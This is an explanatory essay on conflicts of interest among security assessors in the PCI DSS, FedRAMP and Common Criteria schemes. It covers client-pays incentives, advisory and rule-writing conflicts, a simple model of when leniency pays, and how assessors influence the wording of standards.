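# Conflicts of interest when security assessors help write the standards they certify against

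## How a security certificate is produced, and who pays for it

A security certificate is a statement that a company, service or product meets a written set of security requirements, called the standard. Online shops need a certificate to keep taking card payments, cloud providers need one to sell to US federal agencies, and makers of firewalls, smartcards and office printers often need one to sell to governments. The scheme owner owns the standard and sets the rules for certifying against it. The assessor is a private firm that checks the client's security. In most schemes, the client, which is the company being checked, picks the assessor and pays it. A relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate without having paid for it, such as a bank, government agency, insurer or customer.

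This arrangement creates conflicts of interest. An assessor depends on income from the firms it judges, may also sell them advice, and sometimes helps write the standard. These conflicts put the assessor's judgment at risk, though they don't prove misconduct. The size of the risk depends on how each scheme divides these roles.

Relying parties put up with the arrangement because they cannot inspect the client's security themselves. A bank cannot see how a shop stores card numbers, and the shop has a commercial incentive to overstate its security. Economists call this asymmetric information, and Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, explain most certification schemes as a response to it. They use George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are sound and worth $2,000, half are "lemons" worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. At the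 average value of $1,500, hardly anyone with a sound car will sell, so the sound cars disappear and the price falls towards $1,000.

Security has the same problem, since a vendor can hardly charge extra for protection that buyers cannot see. A certificate lets a careful vendor prove its quality, but only if it costs that vendor less than it costs a careless one, a condition Anderson and Fuloria take from the economics of signalling. If assessors pass everybody, a careless vendor gets the certificate for the same fee as a careful one, and the buyer learns nothing from it.

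### From the draft to the relying party

For a large online shop that handles more than six million card payments a year, certification starts long before any assessor visits, with the drafting of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard sets the requirements for protecting cardholder data, and the scheme owner is the PCI Security Standards Council. The council asked for comments on draft text of version 4.0 three times and received more than 6,000 items of feedback from over 200 companies, according to *PCI DSS v4.0*, a slide deck from the assessment firm Schellman (Crane and Desai, 2023).

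The council also decides who may assess. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial enough for the work. Some schemes leave it to a specialist body, but the PCI council does it itself and calls it qualification. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) requires a firm to show auditing experience, carry insurance and keep a conflict-of-interest policy, and bars it from assessing a company that it controls or has invested in. The council, which owns the scheme, also takes money from the firms it supervises: an application fee, a qualification fee for every region a firm works in, an annual renewal fee, and an annual training fee for each employee who assesses.

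The shop now picks a firm from the council's list and pays it. The assessor works on site. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes how assessors check network and database settings, look at software patches and interview staff. The assessor then writes a Report on Compliance, which the shop sends to its acquiring bank, the bank that holds its merchant account and routes its card payments. The bank has its own reason to want the report. Mastercard, for example, reminds its member banks to submit their merchants' compliance validation on time to avoid noncompliance charges.

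The bank and the card brand stand to lose if the report is wrong, yet neither chose or paid the assessor. Cardholders are even further removed from the assessment, and can become relying parties without ever deciding to rely on it. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes disputes over card fraud in which banks cited the certification of their payment systems as evidence against the customer, and often kept the certification reports to themselves.

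### Three schemes

PCI is the most private of the three schemes. Five card brands (Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB) formed the council, which lists two kinds of assessor. A Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) carries out on-site audits, and an Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) scans a merchant's systems over the internet. Which of them a merchant needs depends mainly on its number of card transactions. Each brand or acquiring bank sets its own thresholds, but Rahaman and colleagues give figures that roughly matched most brands in 2019. Above six million transactions a year, a merchant needed a QSA audit, and between one and six million it might need one. Below one million, where most merchants fall, quarterly scans and a questionnaire the merchant filled in itself were enough.

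The council controls how its standard is interpreted as well as what it says. Until the council revised it on August 31, 2026, an entry in its official FAQ told merchants to work out with their QSAs whether criteria meant for the self-assessment questionnaires could narrow a full audit. GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria* explains that many merchants had used the entry to reduce the number of requirements that applied to them. The council can also put an assessor into remediation or revoke its status. Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation A Shot Across The Bow For QSAs* reported that in August 2011 the council revoked the status of a firm called CSO, which had not fixed deficiencies to the council's satisfaction. The first of the eight principles in the PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* is to uphold the best interest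 of the assessor's client, and the principles at the top of the list do not mention the bank that reads the report.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, dates from 2011. Before then, each US agency vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the federal requirements differently, according to ProPublica. The government writes the standard. The security controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and FedRAMP adds its own rules. FedRAMP reissued those rules in June 2026 after a year of public work with agencies, cloud providers, assessors and advisors, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). The new rules changed much of the vocabulary, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists the main changes. An "authorization" is now a "certification",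 and a third-party assessment organization (3PAO) is now an "independent assessor". The Low, Moderate and High levels are now classes B, C and D, with a new entry class A below them.

The FedRAMP (2026) certification rules require a provider seeking certification in classes B to D to submit an assessment that a recognized assessor completed within the previous three months, and to undergo a new one every year. The assessor must determine whether the provider did what its documents describe and whether the measures work. The assessor gives its findings to the provider, which includes them in its own application package, and must then check that the provider has not changed their meaning.

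The service then follows one of two paths to certification. On the agency path, a federal agency sponsors the service, reviews it and signs a formal authorization letter, and FedRAMP does its own central review before granting certification. On the program path, there is no sponsor and FedRAMP makes the official assessment. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors on the program path no longer recommend for or against certification. The agency path belongs to an older type of certification that closes to new entrants in June 2027, so the program path will increasingly be the norm.

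FedRAMP has left the choice of assessor entirely to the provider since the programme's first years, when its page *Selecting a 3PAO* also told the provider to pay. *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, a FedRAMP proposal to make providers disclose those costs, conceded that FedRAMP had no insight into them because providers and assessors contract with each other directly. FedRAMP has more control over who may do the assessments. Under the recognition rules of FedRAMP (2026), an assessor needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), which re-examines it every year. The assessor must complete at least two assessments every two years, and it may not assess a service within two years of advising on it. FedRAMP can demand a corrective action plan or revoke recognition, and a second revocation is final.

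The Common Criteria apply to products such as firewalls, smartcards and databases. They are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, and the newest edition of the part on assurance is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The criteria are a catalogue from which somebody has to select requirements. A protection profile sets the security requirements for a class of products, such as network firewalls, and a security target explains how one particular product meets its requirements. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) shows that government and industry develop the profiles together in the United States. Some profiles belong to international technical communities, which also rule on what their text means. In October 2025 the community for printers and copiers, HCD-iTC (2025), decided to allow a newer federal signature standard in its profile, so that products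 could meet a condition for the US government's product list. A large government buyer can evidently influence a profile even when it does not write it.

A commercial laboratory then tests the product. For example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's list of evaluations in progress shows NetApp's E-Series storage systems with the profile they claim to meet and the laboratory, Lightship Security. In the usual arrangement, which Murdoch and colleagues describe, the vendor selects and pays the laboratory, and a government body grants the certificate based on the laboratory's report. In the United States that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees each evaluation and reviews the results. American laboratories need accreditation from a federal programme, and NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* adds that they must complete a commercial evaluation every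 year under NIAP's oversight, during which NIAP assigns points for the issues it finds. Private firms can also grant certificates. The European Union now has a voluntary scheme based on the Common Criteria, and atsec, a private firm accredited under it, reports that its certification body has issued its first Common Criteria certificates.

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who signs the certificate | Who can punish the assessor |
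|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI | A council founded by the card brands, after industry comment | The client | The client | The assessor | The council |
| FedRAMP | The US government: NIST for the controls, FedRAMP for its own rules | The client | The client | FedRAMP; on the agency path an agency official signs an authorization first | FedRAMP, and A2LA through accreditation |
| Common Criteria | ISO/IEC for the general criteria; governments and industry for protection profiles | The client | The client | Usually a government certifier; in Europe sometimes a private one | The certifier, and the accreditation body |

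The two middle columns are identical, and the schemes differ most in the first. In PCI and FedRAMP, the card brands and federal agencies that rely on the certificate control the text of the standard, whatever advice they take. Under the Common Criteria, the industry that sells a class of product helps to write the requirements for it. The schemes also differ in the signature column. In PCI, the assessor's report goes to the bank without the council's signature, while a FedRAMP assessor knows that a government reviewer will read its work before anyone grants a certificate. That should make a lenient assessment riskier for the assessor, provided the reviewer has the time and will to check the work.

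### From government evaluators to commercial laboratories

Clients did not always choose and pay their examiners. In 1970 a US Department of Defense task force under Willis Ware recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a computer system test it before it handled classified information. The National Security Agency (NSA) later took this approach, using its own engineers to examine vendors' products against a standard known as the Orange Book. The government wrote the standard, ran the tests and relied on the results, so it had little to gain from inaccurate ones.

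The process was slow and expensive. Anderson and Fuloria write that a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter it, and that the evaluation then often took two to three years. Certified products lagged well behind those on the open market. In Europe, state laboratories handled only the highest levels of evaluation, and commercial laboratories did the rest, paid by the vendor and regulated by the government. After the Cold War, the European model prevailed in the form of the Common Criteria. Officials hoped it would spread evaluation beyond defence, increase the number of evaluated products and lower the price.

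The US government partly created the demand for certification. By August 2000, US national security agencies had to give preference to products with Common Criteria accreditation, and NIST had drafted similar advice for civilian agencies, according to Nextgov's *Feds certify lab to test security apps* (2000). The NSA announced four approved commercial laboratories, including Computer Sciences Corporation and Science Applications International Corporation, both large government contractors.

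Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for the change. But they suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be able to choose the laboratory freely when people other than the system's owner have to rely on the certificate, as in card payments. FedRAMP has kept a small part of the older model. Its 2026 rules let it carry out a provider's yearly assessment itself, without a private assessor, but only for services it has explicitly prioritized. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) describes this as extremely rare.

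## Three conflicts that are often confused

Saying that assessors have a conflict of interest only describes their situation, though it can sound like an accusation of cheating. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a security assessor, the primary interest is an accurate verdict on the client's security, because relying parties act on it. The secondary interest is usually money. Wanting money is not wrong, and the conflict exists even if the money never changes a finding.

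Looking at the situation instead of the person is practical because an assessment consists of many small decisions, and an outsider can rarely tell why the assessor made each one. A bank also cannot wait to see whether the decisions were right, since it may only find out after criminals have taken the card numbers.

The National Academies treat a conflict of interest as more severe when more money is at stake, the relationship is long and close, or the professional has a lot of discretion. Independent review makes it less severe, provided the reviewers have no conflict of their own.

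*Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, by Davis and Johnston, uses the law professor Kevin McMunigal's distinction between harm rules, which punish a lawyer for damaging a client, and risk rules, which keep lawyers out of situations where damage is likely. In McMunigal's example, a lawyer signs a lucrative deal for a book about a criminal case and later advises the client to reject a good settlement offer, when a trial would help sell the book. The bad advice harms the client, but the risk began when the lawyer signed the book deal. FedRAMP's ban on assessing a service within two years of advising on it is a risk rule, so an assessor can break it even if the assessment is flawless.

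It also matters whom the professional is supposed to serve. A lawyer mainly serves the client and leaves the other side to find the weak points. Davis and Johnston explain that an auditor must put the public first and look for bad news, even though the company pays the bill. A security assessor's job is much closer to an auditor's, yet the PCI council's list of principles for its assessors starts with the client's best interest, which sounds more like a lawyer's duty.

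### How each conflict can exist alone

A rule-writing conflict arises when an assessor, or a seller of certification, influences the standard it earns money from applying. A similar conflict in US procurement law is called "biased ground rules". Guidance from George Washington University describes a contractor that helps write the specifications for a future government purchase and may tilt them in its own favour.

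If the state pays a national laboratory for every firewall test and vendors cannot choose another laboratory, vendors have no financial influence over it. But if the laboratory's engineers sit on the committee that writes the standard, they could still push for extra tests that protect nobody, because more tests mean a bigger budget, or for tests that only their own equipment can run.

A client-pays conflict arises when an assessor depends for income on the company it judges. Accountants have long faced this conflict. Under the ethics code of the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), a fee that the audit client negotiates and pays always creates a self-interest threat and might create an intimidation threat. Accredia (2020), Italy's accreditation body, likewise regards paying clients as a potential threat to a certifier's impartiality, for example when the certifier has only one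 client or one that matters more than the rest. Accredia responds with closer surveillance and a review of the certifier's accounts, and it accepts the arrangement if the certifier manages the risk.

This conflict can exist without the other two. A scanning firm might have forty merchants as clients, no consulting arm and no contact with the people who write the standard. It can't influence the rules, but a merchant that dislikes its results can hire another firm next quarter.

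An advice conflict arises when the assessor also sells the client consulting, products or repairs related to what it assesses. It can exist without the other two conflicts. Suppose a regulator assigns and pays an inspector to check data centres under rules the inspector did not help write, and the inspector also sells repairs to those data centres. The inspector then has a reason to fail a sound data centre to sell a repair, and later a reason to pass its own bad repair. This conflict can therefore make an assessor too strict or too lenient. A firm that repairs only data centres it never inspects does not have an advice conflict.

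That last case is harder to separate in practice, because this year's consulting customer can be next year's assessment client. The international standard for firms that certify management systems addresses this with a waiting period. According to the clause, quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, the threat to impartiality is significant when a body related to the certifier has advised a client, and a recognized remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying that client. The question came up because several certifiers used freelance auditors, most of whom also worked as consultants. A firm with no consulting arm can therefore acquire the conflict through the people it hires.

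American auditing before 2002 had something like all three conflicts at once. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, generally let the accounting industry set accounting standards. Companies hired and fired their own auditors. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress restricted those other services and created a public board to write auditing standards and inspect the firms. Each conflict needed its own remedy, and Congress provided none for the client-pays conflict, since companies still paid their auditors.

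### Four explanations for a bad certificate

None of these conflicts is itself a failure. A failure is a certificate that relying parties should not have trusted, which can come about in several ways.

Suppose criminals break into a certified online shop through a support account that needed only a password, and the standard has a rule about requiring a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. If the assessor saw that the account had no second factor and marked the requirement as met anyway, that is lax assessment, which means passing a client that the standard, properly applied, would fail. If the assessor didn't know that such accounts existed and never looked for them, that is incompetence. If the shop switched the account off for the week of the visit, that is deception by the client. Finally, the standard may exempt support accounts because the firms that sell remote support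 asked for an exemption. In that case the assessor correctly applied a bad rule, and the problem is a captured standard, one whose content serves those who apply it or are subject to it at the expense of relying parties.

A definition from financial auditing research helps separate laxity from incompetence. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. An auditor that discovers 90% of breaches and reports 60% of those reports 54% of all breaches, and so does one that discovers 60% and reports 90% of those. A relying party cannot tell the two apart, but the first needs oversight because it withholds many of its findings, while the second needs training because it misses many breaches. The two problems can overlap, as when an assessor wins work with a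 very low price and then sends two juniors for a day, more or less choosing not to discover much.

Capture is probably the hardest of these charges to prove, though it is the easiest to make. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which is about government regulation, sets three requirements for proving it. The claimant must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. An industry's benefiting from a rule doesn't prove capture, because firms can benefit by coincidence or from a rule that serves the public well. The book also treats capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak capture", special interests have made the rules worse, but the public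 is still better off with those rules than with none. A security standard could easily be weakly captured in this sense.

Some bad certificates fit none of the four explanations. The IBM 4758 was an add-on card that stored cryptographic keys for banks. As Murdoch and colleagues recount, it earned the highest level under FIPS-140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, after a stringent evaluation of its hardware and core software. The evaluation did not cover the IBM program on the card meant to stop any one person from extracting the most sensitive keys. Researchers found they could make the card generate two short keys, work out both by brute force (which took two days in 2001) and join them into one long key. The card accepted the result as a strong key and would use it to encrypt its other long keys for export, so an attacker could decrypt them all.

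The evaluators may have done everything the standard required, but nobody had evaluated the part the banks cared about. To call that capture, one would need evidence that someone who stood to gain had kept the program out of the evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues mention only a general economic pressure to certify whatever is most expedient.

### When leniency pays

A simple model can show how money might make an assessor lax. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

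Suppose an assessor finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, there is a probability q that the client leaves. The assessor would then lose the future assessment fees R and any advisory income A from that client, so a strict finding costs it q(R + A) on average. If it lets the fault pass, it keeps the client, but there is a probability d that somebody discovers the leniency. The assessor then suffers a loss L, which might include damages, a revoked licence and the departure of other clients. On average leniency costs dL. It pays when

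q(R + A) > dL

or, put another way, when d is below q(R + A)/L.

If R is $300,000, q is 0.3, L is $2 million and the assessor sells no advice (so A is zero), a strict finding costs the assessor $90,000 on average. Dividing that by L shows that leniency pays when the chance of discovery is below 4.5%. If the assessor also has an advisory contract worth $200,000, a strict finding costs $150,000 on average and the threshold rises to 7.5%. The scheme owner then has to catch lenient assessors considerably more often to deter them, even though the client's security hasn't changed.

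A scheme owner could try to change each of these variables. If the scheme assigned assessors and clients could not drop them, q would be zero and leniency would never pay. A ban on advising clients removes A. The threat of losing a licence is meant to raise L, but it works only if assessors believe it. In 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no testing laboratory that had lost its licence under FIPS-140 or the Common Criteria, while laboratories complained that their high standards had lost them business. If that was typical, q was noticeable and dL was small. The PCI council revoked an assessor's status in 2011, so the threat was at least real in that scheme.

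The wording of the standard affects d because leniency can be punished only if a reviewer checks the assessment and can prove the finding wrong. Suppose the scheme owner rechecks one assessment in ten. If the standard requires a second login factor for all remote access, a reviewer might be able to prove a lenient finding wrong 80% of the time. Then d is 10% × 80% = 8%, and leniency is unprofitable even with the advisory contract. If the standard requires only "appropriate" protection for remote access, the assessor can argue that a long password was appropriate. If that reduces the reviewer's success rate to 40%, d falls to 4%, which makes leniency profitable even without the advisory contract.

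A rule-writing conflict can make a client-pays conflict worse, because an assessor that argues for the word "appropriate" while the committee is drafting the standard makes its own later leniency safer, whether it meant to or not.

An accounting experiment gives some support for this. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method. The answer depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated", a phrase in the accounting standards that was loose enough to support either decision. When the engagement posed a moderate risk to the auditors, they allowed the aggressive method and read the standard in a way that justified it. When the risk was high, they required the conservative method and read the standard conservatively.

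Precise rules are not always better, because people can exploit exact wording. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a paper on accounting rules, cites earlier research in which managers used exact rules to structure transactions to suit themselves. A client can do the same with an exact security rule, for instance by moving a weak system just outside its scope. There are also honest reasons for loose wording, since technology changes faster than committees can update the rules.

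### What the model leaves out

The assessor in the model knows that the client should fail and weighs only gains and losses. Many assessors would report the fault whatever the consequences, because they take pride in the work or would be ashamed not to. Others make honest mistakes. The model also treats the firm as one person. Moore and colleagues point out that an audit firm may survive losing any one client, while the career of the partner in charge of the account may not. For that partner, q(R + A) is large, and most of L falls on colleagues.

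People also tend to risk a possible disaster later rather than accept a certain loss today, so leniency could be tempting even where it is unprofitable in the model. The model also treats each decision as independent, although one year's decision can affect the next. Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in one year, accepts something slightly worse the next year to justify the first decision, then approves a clear violation rather than admit to the earlier two. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are working together on a cover-up.

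The most serious omission is probably unconscious bias. Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is the exception, and that most professionals slant their conclusions without noticing. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found in experiments that affiliation with an interested party biased people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. An assessor with this bias does not feel lenient, so a bigger penalty for leniency may have little effect. Removing the cause of the bias, such as the client's power to dismiss the assessor, looks more promising.

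### What would count as evidence

Re-testing is the most direct check on an assessment. A second assessor, whom the client neither chose nor paid, examines the same system against the same standard. If the second assessor finds serious faults that the first did not report, something went wrong, but it may be unclear what, because the client could have changed the system between assessments or hidden the faults from the first assessor.

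Planted faults remove that uncertainty. A researcher builds a system with known weaknesses, hires assessors in the ordinary way and counts what they report. Because the researcher is the client and knows the faults exist, missed faults can be attributed to incompetence or laxity rather than deception by the client. To help distinguish between the two, the researcher could give the same assessors a similar system when no future business depends on the result. If they find the faults then, lack of skill does not explain why they missed them the first time.

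To test whether the client-pays conflict matters, researchers have to compare assessors who are paid in different ways. They should assign assessors to companies at random if possible, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Otherwise, careful companies may choose strict assessors, whose good results would then reflect their clients' carefulness. Studies without random assignment can be inconclusive. Some of the auditing studies that Moore and colleagues cite found that high consulting fees had biased auditors, and others disputed this.

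Documents matter most for a captured standard, because drafts, comments and votes can show who asked for a change and what happened to the request. But they need careful reading. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the federal railroad commission, since it could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have long quoted his letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter records only an interested party's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission did.

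The absence of incriminating documents also proves little. At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo that would show an auditor knowingly distorting an audit to protect consulting income, and the industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. If the bias is mostly unconscious, as Moore and colleagues believe, nobody would have written such a memo.

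People often cite a breach after certification as evidence against the assessor because such breaches are easy to find. Heartland, a payment processor, had passed its PCI assessment before criminals got in. But suppose honest and competent assessors certify 1,000 well-run companies against a good standard, and 2% of such companies suffer a breach in a given year. Then 20 companies with valid certificates will be breached that year. A breached company may also have changed its systems after the assessment or deceived its assessor. A breach is a good reason to review the assessment file and re-test, but it is evidence about the assessor only if that assessor's clients suffer breaches more often than similar companies with other assessors.

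The other is a high pass rate. Companies prepare for an assessment, and those with no hope of passing may never apply. Many of the rest fix what the assessor finds before the final report. A strict assessor could therefore pass 99% of its clients, and the number of faults it made them repair would be a better measure of its strictness. A high pass rate becomes suspicious when it stays high while an independent measure gets worse. In 2000, according to figures that Moore and colleagues quote, 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations to their clients were still "strong buy", "buy" or "hold", although the Nasdaq index lost 41% that year. A low pass rate doesn't guarantee rigour either if the assessor also sells the repairs.

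## When assessors or certification sellers shape the standard

The wording of a standard affects how easily an assessor can get away with a lenient finding, and assessors often have some say in that wording. Critics argue that this harms relying parties, such as banks and customers. Their argument depends on four premises: assessors have influence over the text; they want something different from what relying parties want; the committee would have written something else without them; and the difference leaves relying parties less secure or makes them pay more for the same security.

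Influence is the only one of the four premises that is easy to look up, because scheme owners often publish the names of the firms that advise them. A firm's name on a committee list shows that it has a conflict of interest in writing the rules, but the standard is captured only if all four premises hold.

### Who can change the text of PCI DSS

Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Management Committee Rules of Procedure* (2025), working groups draft the standards. Only council staff, the founding card brands, and strategic and affiliate members can join a group. A council employee chairs it and decides when there is enough agreement to move on. The founding and strategic members then vote in two committees, and the lower one has to approve the draft unanimously. A major revision also goes out for comment and then to the Board of Advisors. According to the council's *Board of Advisors*,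 the board's members can vote for or against the revision before release.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Rights & Responsibilities* bars any firm the council has approved as an assessor from ordinary membership, from which most of the board comes. A separate unit of such a firm may still join if it certifies that it is independent of the assessment business, but it may not send the firm's assessors to members' meetings.

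IBM's case shows why the exception needs watching. IBM was on the PCI Security Standards Council's first panel of assessors in 2018, and the council (2025) lists it on the Board of Advisors for 2025–2027. That would be proper if IBM has stopped assessing or if a separate unit holds the seat.

| Stage | Who decides or takes part | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Council staff and founding, strategic and affiliate members | Nothing directly |
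| Task forces that advise on drafts | People whom a committee or working group chair invites, usually from member organizations | Take part only if invited |
| Guidance on applying the standard | Special interest groups | Join and help write it |
| Comment rounds | Members, assessors, laboratories and others | Comment |
| Committee votes | Founding and strategic members | Nothing |
| Board vote on major revisions | 64 organizations | Nothing, unless a separate unit of the firm has a seat |

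Assessors therefore influence the standard mainly by commenting on drafts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How Industry Feedback Is Shaping the Future of PCI DSS* reports that members and assessors sent more than 3,200 comments on the first draft of version 4.0. Merchants wrote almost 40% of the members' comments. The council gave no similar figure for assessors, which is the figure relevant to conflicts of interest.

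In one comment round, a few assessors had better access than most of the industry. *Limited Revision Planned for PCI DSS v4.0* (Goodspeed, 2023) announced a small revision of the standard and invited three groups to comment: the Board of Advisors, the top tier of paying members, and the Global Executive Assessor Roundtable, which is the council's panel of assessors. Ordinary members and assessors outside the roundtable were not invited.

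The revision added no requirements. It fixed typing errors and clarified the "focus and intent" of some existing requirements. However, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comment (RFC) Process Guide* (2021) allows a limited revision to change the detailed requirements and testing procedures to make their intent clearer. A change from "all remote access" to "appropriate" protection could therefore be described as a clarification. The roundtable had an opportunity to influence the text, though nothing public shows what its members asked for.

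The membership ban also does not cover firms that sell security products. The Board of Advisors includes Jscrambler, Source Defense and HUMAN Security, which sell tools for controlling the scripts that run on payment pages. Version 4.0 introduced requirements for controlling those scripts. These firms probably know more about script attacks than most other board members do, but they would also sell more if the next version required more protection. They can vote, and their interest in the text is at least as direct as an assessor's.

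### What the assessor roundtable does

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Global Executive Assessor Roundtable* describes a panel of senior executives whose work mostly concerns the rules for assessors. The panel meets quarterly and advises on assessor programmes, training and qualification requirements. To be eligible, a firm must have assessed for seven years, take part in at least three of the council's assessor programmes and do business in at least three regions. The council's Executive Committee appoints the members for two years.

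ATM Marketplace's *PCI SSC aims to improve payment security through assessor roundtable* (2018) lists the 20 firms in the first roundtable. The PCI Security Standards Council (2026) named 33 for 2026–2028, including at least 14 of the original 20. Integrity360, one of the 33, reports that the council chose them from 421 organizations worldwide. If 421 is the total number of assessor firms, about 8% of them represent the rest.

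Advice on qualification rules creates a different conflict from advice on the data security standard. Established firms gain when newcomers find it harder to qualify, because they then have fewer competitors and can charge clients more. Relying parties such as banks might not mind, and could even benefit, since strict entry rules could keep out cheap and careless firms. Recommending stricter rules is therefore the roundtable's clearest chance to serve its own interests, mainly at the expense of merchants and smaller assessors.

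The council expects members to represent "the views and interests of the PCI assessor and assessed communities". As a reader of the report, the bank belongs to neither community, so it has to rely on the card brands' votes and on the banks that sit on the Board of Advisors.

Publicity about the roundtable makes it sound more powerful. A 2022 announcement by ControlCase, another member, quotes Lance Johnson, then the council's director, crediting the roundtable with perspectives that "influence and shape the development of PCI Security Standards and programs". Johnson's successor, Gina Gobeyn, used the same words about VikingCloud in 2024. In the council's own 2026 announcement, Gobeyn talked about assessors' skills and training instead. The stock phrase is weak evidence, because member firms have reason to advertise their influence and the council has reason to thank its volunteers. The invitation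 to comment on the 2023 revision is better evidence, because it concerned the text of PCI DSS.

### Did an assessor help write the original standard?

VikingCloud, an assessor, claims a much larger role. In its 2024 announcement about the roundtable, the company said that more than 20 years earlier it "helped develop standards that became the PCI DSS". If so, a firm that has sold PCI assessments for many years helped create the demand for them.

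According to SecureTrust's *About Us*, the firm is now part of VikingCloud and in 2020 belonged to Trustwave, then a large PCI assessor. A sales sheet from January 2020 already said the firm "pioneered" the standard (SecureTrust, 2020), in a list of selling points next to the claim to be the world's number one assessor. "Pioneered" could mean that the firm wrote part of the standard, or only that it was among the first to assess against it.

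Other sources credit the card companies. Visa's *Security Standards* describes PCI DSS as the result of a cooperative effort between Visa and Mastercard. Trustwave told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2011), filed for a planned public share sale, that the PCI council created the requirements. That can't be quite right either, because a timeline from the PCI Security Standards Council (2025) dates the first version to December 2004 and the council itself to September 2006.

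Trustwave had a strong reason to tell investors that it had helped write the standard its business depended on, so its different account in 2011 counts somewhat against the later claim. It doesn't refute the claim, because Visa or Mastercard could have hired a security firm to work on their earlier programmes without crediting it publicly. So far, the claim rests on the company's own marketing, though a contract, draft or list of contributors from before December 2004 could settle the question. Even if the claim is true, it concerns a text that the council has since rewritten several times.

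### More requirements or looser ones?

The second premise, that assessors want something different from relying parties, is harder to apply than it looks because assessors' own interests conflict with each other.

An assessor might favour more requirements, more frequent tests and mandatory outside audits for companies that now assess themselves, because these would give it more work to sell. Trustwave's revenue grew from $58.3 million in 2008 to $111.5 million in 2010, and it told investors that it expected banks to increasingly enforce PCI. It also estimated that, because of PCI, over half of US firms were subject to a data security standard. Digital Transactions' *Trustwave Hitches Its Planned Public Offering to the PCI Star* reported that the company listed chip cards among its risks, since customers might see its products as less critical. A firm in that position could prefer a standard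 that gives merchants little credit for technology that makes its products unnecessary.

At PCI, though, the most valuable change for QSAs would be a lower threshold for mandatory audits. Moving it from six million card payments a year to one million would create a lot of work for them, but the card brands and acquiring banks set those thresholds. QSAs therefore couldn't gain mandatory audits by changing the text of PCI DSS.

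Assessors might instead want fewer or vaguer requirements, because easy rules keep clients happy and vague ones protect a lenient assessor. The incentive also depends on pricing. An assessor that charges by the day earns more from extra tests, while one on a fixed fee has to do them without extra pay, at least until it can renegotiate.

A single revision can fit both predictions. By the council's timeline, the standard had 370 requirements before version 4.0 and more than 500 after it. Version 4.0 also introduced a "customized approach", which lets a client meet the aim of a requirement in its own way and requires the assessor to devise a suitable test. That gives assessors more work and more discretion. But the card brands could have wanted both changes for good reasons, such as new attacks and new technology, and the totals don't show who asked for what. A higher count can also come partly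 from splitting old requirements into smaller ones.

Another change looks more like a favour to clients. The council had planned an "in place with remediation" reporting option for controls that failed at first but that the client fixed before the assessment ended. Wolf & Company's *PCI SSC Eliminates “In Place With Remediation”* explains that the council dropped it amid concerns that it would create different degrees of compliance and cause contractual trouble for service providers. Assessors would note areas for improvement on a separate worksheet instead. Service providers had a reason to want the option gone, and assessors may have had one too, since a bank could have used the list of repaired faults to judge how strict the assessor was. Wolf & Company doesn't identify who raised the concerns.

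### The record that could settle it

The council already collects most of what a researcher would need. For each comment, its process guide requires a record of the company and its type, the part of the standard, the full comment with any suggested solution, and the council's response. Possible responses include "addressed in whole or in part" and several kinds of "not adopted".

A researcher could sort the comments on one part of the standard. Requirement 8, on passwords and multi-factor authentication, would be a good choice because it drew the most comments on version 4.0 (Laszig, 2022). For each comment, the researcher would note whether the proposed change would add work for assessors and whether it would make the test more or less exact.

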